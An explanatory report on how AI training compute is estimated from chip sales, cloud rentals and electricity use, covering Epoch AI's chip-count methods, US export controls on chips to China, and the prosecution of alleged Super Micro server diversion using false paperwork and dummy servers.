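# Chip sales, cloud use and electricity as measures of AI training runs, and how these measures are evaded

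## What a training run uses and what outsiders can count

Governments and researchers can rarely observe an AI training run directly, so they estimate how much computation it used from the specialised chips, rented computing time and electricity it consumed. Each of these is a proxy, meaning something outsiders can measure in place of the computation itself.

A training run, which stays hidden from outsiders, is the process in which a developer sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) by computation on data. A language model's data are mostly text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The largest runs of their day, called "frontier" runs, use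 thousands of chips at once. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that these runs usually last two to four months and that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its model Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2024, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI became the first to reach 100,000 H100s.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Regulators care about this total because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because a developer can calculate it before the run begins. European Union law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a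 one followed by 25 zeros). Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024.

Developers almost certainly know the figures for their own runs, since the expense is too large to leave unaccounted for, but few publish them. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of the new "reasoning" models that had described its training methods or its division of compute in any detail. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed regulatory arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking a reported total or finding an undeclared run.

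### The two formulas

An analyst can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an early guide by a research group that tracks AI development, describes both methods. The hardware formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

"Chips" means the chips used in the run, which may be fewer than the developer owns. Time is the length of the run in seconds. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, as listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Analysts commonly round this to 10^15.

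This factor is the most public of the four, but it is easy to misread. It depends on how many bits the run uses for each number. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same chip as with 16-bit numbers. Manufacturers also quote a "sparse" speed, which applies only to calculations where half of the parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. Nvidia's figure for its GB200 rack of 72 chips is 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that this is the sparse speed. The ordinary ("dense") speed is half of that, or about 2.5 × 10^15 per chip, so an analyst who uses the sparse figure by mistake doubles the estimate.

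Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is harder to estimate. Chips fall short of their peak because data take time to move through memory and some calculations must wait for the results of others. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a later guide, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. When a developer reports no figure, Epoch AI's researchers use one from comparable models of the same period. They often have to do this; when Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its components, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

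The values that developers do report vary widely. *Deep Ignorance* reports a measured 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56% of the peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running in the main phase, 18% once the average includes the slow periods after restarts, and 7.7% for a later phase with very long texts. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on the model of that name, gives about 21% for one phase, 14% and 8% for others, and less than 10% throughout post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. EngGPT2 was a small run of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and a frontier developer with far more money at stake may well do better. Still, a guess of 40% for either of these models would have been about twice the main-phase figure.

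To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. As is common, the Beam developers leave this repeated work out of their utilisation figure, so a chip can be a good deal busier than the figure suggests.

The second formula needs no hardware at all:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The formula includes only active parameters, those used for a given token, because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only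 some of the model's parts.

The formula also leaves out attention, the component that relates the tokens of a text to one another and requires more computation as the text gets longer. For most runs so far, the omission is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But that model was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if developers begin to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

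According to earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite, the results of the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique, and requires less sensitive information than the model's design and the size of its dataset. They would have developers report both results, since a large gap between them is a sign that something is wrong. An outsider without the developer's cooperation can usually use only the hardware method. Parameter and token counts are often secret, but chips have to be obtained, housed and supplied with power.

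### A worked example

Take 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the formula gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

or 21.6 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour. This is somewhat less than Llama 3.1 405B took.

Even if the analyst has the chips and the dates exactly right, the estimate can still vary three- or fourfold. At 20% utilisation the total falls to 1.6 × 10^25, and at 60% it rises to 4.7 × 10^25. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers and still reached 40% of the higher peak, the total is about 6 × 10^25.

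The total does not identify the model either. By the parameter formula, 3 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 400 billion active parameters on about 13 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion on about 52 trillion. Both runs would use the same chips for the same ninety days, so outsiders could not distinguish them from purchase orders or power bills.

### Capacity acquired, rented and running

Chip sales give information about the first two factors of the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed. They show how much capacity buyers have acquired, but not whether the chips have been used. In November 2026, around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those chips, sixty times as many as in the example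 above, were not training anything during that time.

The records of cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, also show how long chips were used. For billing, a provider already logs those hours, along with which chips a customer had, their network connections and their power draw. Ansari rates this as the most readily available form of monitoring. But one provider's records cover only its own business, so they miss chips that a developer owns and any part of a job that the customer has placed with a competitor.

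Electricity use reflects chips that are running, not those sitting in a warehouse. A large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can load a data centre in much the same way, so meter readings alone are not enough to identify training. Some governments have begun to ask for more than one of these records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

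None of this shows by itself what the chips computed. The same 10,000 H100s over the same ninety days could produce one large model, forty small ones or a string of failed experiments, or they could spend the whole period running a finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Richer data can narrow the possibilities. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip-activity readings have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody was trying to fool them. The models themselves may also provide evidence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026) describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of Chinese models and took them as signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If the finding holds up, it is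 evidence of which chips a developer used, but not of how many or for how long.

### A ceiling is not a measurement

Sales, rentals and electricity all describe capacity, so multiplying them out gives an analyst the most training that the capacity would allow. The figure of 3 × 10^25 in the example is a measurement only if somebody knows that those chips spent those days on one run at that utilisation. If the analyst knows only that a company owns 10,000 H100s, the same arithmetic gives an amount of training that the company could have done.

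People often confuse a best estimate with a ceiling, and they tend to do so when choosing the utilisation. A best estimate should use a typical value, such as 40%. A ceiling should use the highest value a good engineering team could plausibly reach and the fastest number format that would still work, because a capable developer could exceed a ceiling built on typical values. With 60% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, the ceiling for 10,000 H100s over ninety days is above 9 × 10^25 operations, three times the estimate from typical values.

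A ceiling can rule out a training run. Even at 60% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, a company with 2,000 H100s would reach only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, too few to complete the example run. This conclusion holds only if the company had no other chips. A ceiling is weak evidence that a run took place, because a company with enough chips to train a frontier model may have used them to serve customers instead.

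To actually measure a training run, Erben and colleagues would want logs of chip activity over the whole run, the utilisation achieved and the peak speed for the number format in use. The developer or its cloud provider holds all of this information. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, which makes a separate log for every chip unwieldy, so they would let developers submit averages. They also warn that the result is an approximation even with full cooperation, because low-level software and the chips' instruction sets affect the final count.

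### How the counts go wrong

Chip sales can be a misleading measure of who is training models because a seller's records end at delivery. The buyer may then ship the chips to another user (diversion) or keep them and rent them out over a network (remote access), so the recorded buyer may not be the one using the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the first half of the 2020s. Meanwhile, companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, could apparently rent time on them abroad. An accurate table of imports by country could therefore still mislead a reader about who was training models.

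A record can also be false from the start. A buyer may name an end user who will never receive the chips, or a developer may report a smaller run than it carried out. More records of the same kind do not help much, since the buyer or developer can falsify those too. A second source that they do not control, such as a power meter or an inspector in the building, helps more.

Finally, an analyst with complete and honest records can still reach the wrong conclusion if the run needed less than they assumed. Shorter number formats and better engineering let a developer perform the same number of operations in fewer chip-hours, which makes it harder to estimate FLOP from hardware. Capability is also harder to infer from FLOP, because better data and model designs let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Post-training can make this second effect extreme. Erben and colleagues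 describe one stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI. The stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 and took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against some 4 × 10^25 for the model it started from. The gain is modest, but the stage used only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the original training, too little to show up in any count of chips or kilowatt-hours.

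### The US export controls

Much of the public evidence on who holds which chips exists because of US export controls. These took their present form in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment to make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, and in 2023 the bureau controlled those too, partly by scoring chips on their total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. Nvidia then offered the weaker H20. The bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in 2024, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration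 declined to enforce. The Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, then approved its sale in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began licensing the stronger H200 case by case, subject to testing in the United States and alongside a 25% import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping them. In the same month, November 2026, the bureau extended licensing to chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*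 (2026).

The export controls have always been meant to deny access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. A licensing officer can decide whether a shipment may leave without knowing how many FLOP the chips will later perform. But the controls also produce records, all of which researchers use: licence applications, end-user declarations, customer checks, company disclosures to investors and, when a scheme comes to light, court filings.

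Analysts who count chips from export-control records are using them for a purpose they were not made for, and the records are biased. Ansari observes that the controls depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but provide none of these abilities themselves. Buyers and sellers have little reason to lie about the customer when a sale is legal, but once the law forbids it, a buyer who still wants the chips has a strong reason to falsify the end-user declaration, the document an analyst would most like to count from.

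## Estimating the world's AI chips from Nvidia's sales

The most complete public count of AI chips starts from Nvidia's quarterly accounts. Their large advantage over export paperwork is that diverted chips still appear in the world total, because a buyer who lies about a chip's destination does not change Nvidia's revenue. But Nvidia reports sales in dollars and seldom says how many chips it sold, so researchers at Epoch AI estimate the number of chips from the revenue, then convert it to a common unit of computing power. They publish the results in a database of sales since 2022, with companion databases on who owns the chips and who uses them.

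### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells its AI chips, which it calls GPUs, through its Data Center division, and it splits that division's revenue into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI excludes Networking (the cables and switches that join chips into clusters) and starts from Compute revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. A small part of Compute revenue comes from software and rented computing time, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of it as hardware.

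Next, the researchers divide each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives reveal a good deal when they discuss earnings. Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200), brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Where the researchers have little information, they simplify by grouping the H100 and H200 together and counting sales of the L40, a less powerful data-centre chip, as zero.

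Prices are the least certain input. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources give the price of the chip alone and others include a share of the server. One breakdown of an eight-chip H100 server puts the server's price 38% above the price of its chips. Nvidia sells some chips alone and some in servers, so its revenue per chip falls between the two prices. For 2025, the researchers use $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200, $10,000 to $13,000 for the H20 (the weakened version for China), and $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the first main Blackwell chip. They describe the B200 range as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of the $35,000 to $40,000 that the evidence suggested.

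Revenue divided by price gives the number of chips. To add different chip models together, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the results where it can. The top of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the bottom.

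### One quarter worked through

In the quarter from February to April 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 13% of compute sales, so compute revenue was about $35 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, there is $34 billion to divide among the chips. Blackwell accounted for about 70% and the H20 for 13%, which leaves 17% for the H100 and H200. The prices below are midpoints of the ranges above.

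| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $24.0 billion | $37,200 | 645,000 | 2.5 | 1,610,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.8 billion | $25,600 | 228,000 | 1 | 228,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 61,000 |
| Total | $34.4 billion | | 1,277,000 | | 1,900,000 |

The 2.5 for the B200 follows from Epoch AI's estimate that 100,000 Blackwells at a site in Abilene, Texas, equal about 250,000 H100s. The figure for the H20 comes from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, which puts the H100 at up to 6.69 times the H20's speed. H20s made up nearly a third of the quarter's chips but about 3% of the computing power, so counting chips would badly overstate China's share. Setting every price to the top or bottom of its range changes the total to 1.7 million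 or 2.2 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for uncertainty about the split between models.

If all these chips spent ninety days on one training run, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the hardware formula gives a total of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 150 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The upper limit, at 60% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, is 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

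Nobody could have carried out that run, because every company that bought from Nvidia that quarter, in the United States, China and everywhere else, would have had to pool its chips. An upper limit on a real developer's training run has to start from that developer's share of the chips, which Nvidia's revenue does not show.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that put cumulative shipments outside China at 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. According to the slide's small print, Blackwell has two GPUs per chip, because Huang was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A Blackwell package, the unit that customers buy and others call a GPU, contains two dies, so 6 million dies are 3 million packages. Epoch AI compares its own estimate with the 3 million figure. An analyst who missed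 the small print would have overcounted by 3 million chips, or about 7.5 million H100-equivalents at the ratio used above.

For the same period, the revenue method gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too few. Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million packages would have appeared on Huang's slide as about 5 million dies. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but suggest that they may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, set the Blackwell price too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper variants.

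Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from those 4 million Hopper chips, or $25,000 each. The researchers attribute about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but 4.2 million at close to $30,000. According to their notes, they raised their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in view of Huang's figures, so the Hopper result is not a fully independent test of the method. They note no such adjustment to their Blackwell prices, so the 15% error is a better guide to how well the method works.

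Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, which are harder to count because it reports no separate quarterly revenue for them. The researchers estimated the number from the size of Amazon's data centres and analysts' guesses about its main customer, the AI developer Anthropic. In January 2026 they published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon reported a month later. They now use Amazon's number.

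### Who made the chips and who owns them

Google's TPU chips fall between these two cases. Google buys them through the chip designer Broadcom, which publishes its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of Broadcom's 2025 revenue to TPUs. It estimates the price of each TPU model by adding up the costs of silicon, memory and packaging and applying a profit margin of around 60%, then divides revenue by price to get the number of chips. This method gives a price of $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm had estimated $8,000, and if that were right, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

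Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by all the designers it covers at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The latest quarterly breakdown by designer, in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, covers the last three months of that year. It gives 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. These figures are not equally reliable. Huawei's is almost exactly a quarter of the 530,000 that Epoch estimates for all of 2025, which suggests that someone divided an annual estimate by four.

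Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents. There is no newer total, but Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year. A Russian news report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the total in mid-2026 should have been around 31 million.

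Epoch AI makes further estimates to work out who owns the chips. Nvidia says that a few very large cloud and internet companies, the "hyperscalers", account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share (Microsoft's is about 21% of the total), and Epoch AI adjusts these shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' own capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta had roughly 2.3 million, the cloud company CoreWeave about 850,000 and xAI 550,000. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

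### From chips to training

Many of the chips in these totals are not training anything, and some are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a manufacturer that still has to build the chip into a server. The finished server then needs a building and a power supply. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if the usual delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave probably had about 79,000 GPUs waiting for power then, or 15% of its stock. The researchers inferred this rough figure from the company's spending plans.

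Of the chips that do run, a large share belongs to companies or departments that never train a frontier model. About half of Google's capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the rest with services such as the recommender systems that choose what users see next. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 gave recommender systems about half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five best-supplied AI developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

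| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips then operating. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so two of the three largest users would barely appear in a table of chip owners. Chips can also change users quickly without changing owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself.

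Even inside one of these companies, frontier training runs use less than half of the computing. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference for its users and research and development. In 2024, research and development took more than half, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If experiments also took most of the research computing in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity.

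Assumptions about how a company uses its chips can change an estimate about twelvefold. OpenAI's whole fleet, running at 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in ninety days. A quarter of the fleet under typical conditions would perform 1.4 × 10^27. Both figures depend on knowing the size of the fleet, which is possible for OpenAI only because the company disclosed how much power its data centres have.

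Growth in the total is just as hard to interpret. The comparison behind the 2.6-fold rise also included an estimate of how many requests the world's chips could serve at once for AI agents, systems that work through long tasks with a great deal of text in memory. That capacity rose 4.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips matter more for this kind of inference than raw speed does. Epoch models a GB300 system as delivering eight times as much of this inference per chip as an H200, a far larger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations. In a test with one real AI model, the GB300 reached only about half its modelled rate. Blackwells bought to serve customers add as much to the H100-equivalent total as Blackwells bought for training.

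### Chips missing from the count

Nvidia's sales exclude about a third of the computing power that the five designers shipped in late 2025. Most of that third was in chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres. Epoch AI counts those chips but leaves out Meta's in-house chips, of which Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands", and chips from Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. The researchers think these omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but acknowledge that this estimate rests partly on their belief that they would have heard about anything bigger.

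The database never removes retired chips, though a chip typically lasts perhaps three to six years. This has little effect on the estimate while sales are growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold before 2024 make up about 9% of the total at the end of 2025, and removing them all would change the estimate by less than the uncertainty in prices does. This would no longer hold if sales levelled off.

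Resale doesn't change the world total, but it makes the breakdown by owner less accurate. Epoch AI assumes that chips attributed to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI stayed with them, and it estimates smuggling into China separately, at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers' official purchases of Nvidia chips since 2022 total only about 400,000, so smuggling may have exceeded official purchases.

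Chinese-made chips are the hardest to count, because Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, publishes nothing comparable to Nvidia's accounts. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI favors the SemiAnalysis figure because the work behind it is more detailed. The Commerce Department's figure is weakly supported, at least in the version that John Moolenaar, who chairs a House panel on China, used in a July 2025 letter. According to Tom's Hardware, that version is based on the assumption that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 200,000 dies for Huawei in 2024 and would make the same number in 2025.

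Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei also depended on dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC made dies for a front customer, and they ended up with Huawei. TSMC's records list such dies under the front customer, and SMIC's output doesn't include them, so an analyst would have to count finished Ascends to include them in Huawei's total. Those dies may explain much of the fourfold disagreement, since the Commerce Department may have meant only chips made entirely in China. If Huawei built many of its 2025 chips from dies it had already stockpiled, a forecast of 800,000 a year also overstates what Chinese factories could produce without them.

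Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, are much easier to count because its annual report gives the number it sold in 2025. The researchers subtract some small embedded chips from that number and estimate that about 110,000 were Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip. Each is equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, so they add only about 29,000 H100-equivalents, but Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

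### Licences and shipments to China

Sales figures for legal exports to China can now be compared with export licence data. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, a chip of similar strength. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million of these chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868. The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Several of the approved orders are marked "not shipped".

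Deliveries were far smaller. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients it hoped to begin shipping a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). By May about ten companies had clearance to buy, but none had received a chip. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia now says its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

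The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so an analyst who assumed that every approved chip had been delivered would have added about 880,000 H100-equivalents to the 400,000 that Chinese customers had officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. That would have more than tripled the total. But The Straits Times reported $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed sales. If those sales were all H200s at Epoch's 2025 prices, they came to only 80,000 to 110,000 chips, or about a tenth of what the bureau had approved.

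## The Super Micro case: servers sold to one buyer and sent to another

Nvidia's revenue includes the chips that smugglers divert to China, but sales records list the wrong owner and country for them. The best-known prosecution for such diversion involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers, the machines that hold AI chips in a data centre. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded it and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker.

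The official buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call only Company-1. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of the manufacturer's servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were illegally sent on to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no total for the whole scheme, only "massive quantities", so the amount diverted could be anywhere from $510 million to nearly the full $2.5 billion.

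### The paperwork

Exporting these servers to China required a licence from the Commerce Department, and neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had one. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had Company-1's executives order the servers as if for the company's own use, while brokers dealt with the real customers in China. The defendants and the executives then allegedly prepared documents naming Company-1 as the end user, and used them to falsify Super Micro's customer record and get the orders through its internal approval.

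Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1, so its shipping records up to that point could have been accurate. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while the paperwork still listed them as being in Southeast Asia.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Comparing a buyer's purchases with its floor space is a sensible check and might well catch a front company that had prepared only one set of papers. If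 prosecutors are right, it failed here because the same people controlled both the purchases and the evidence of floor space.

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang also worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped manage what auditors could see. The compliance team was therefore checking a customer whose backers included a member of Super Micro's own board.

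### The count of August 2025

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China and that the defendants had set out non-working replicas in their place. They allege that the whole scheme used thousands of these replicas.

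The count of 2,107 objects in the warehouse may have been correct. The mistake was to assume that an object with the right case and label was a working server. At eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold about 16,900 AI chips, and an analyst who used the audit to locate chips by country would have put all of them in Southeast Asia. The audit would have looked like unusually good evidence because someone had done the count in person.

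To identify a dummy server, an inspector has to switch it on or open it and look at the chips. Checking two thousand servers this way would be slow, but a sample is enough. If all the servers were dummies, the first one tested would reveal the scheme. If only a tenth were, a random sample of 30 would include at least one dummy about 96% of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host could choose only working servers.

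In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies and put serial-number labels on them. Inspectors use serial numbers to match a machine to a particular sale, so the labels would make the dummies look like the servers Super Micro had sold. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun working on the labels. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors also allege Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. The Justice Department describes the preparations as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that they fooled anyone.

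In a separate case, a check before delivery stopped a similar order. According to the Department of Justice, the order dated from October 2023 and was for servers supposedly bound for Thailand. The purchase fell through after a Californian company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried and failed to verify the end user. In April 2024, one of the defendants allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate that named it as the end user. A seller can refuse an order because it cannot verify the buyer's account, but once the servers have left, an auditor has to show that they are missing, which is much harder if look-alikes are in the warehouse.

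### What Sun has admitted and Liaw denies

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports, from a court filing, that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but the plea may have come in October, because Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* refers to 2 November as a future date. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

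Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to begin that November. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the trial was postponed to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed at a June hearing that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could turn up documents useful to the defence. The trial may have been postponed again, since EconoTimes wrote in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

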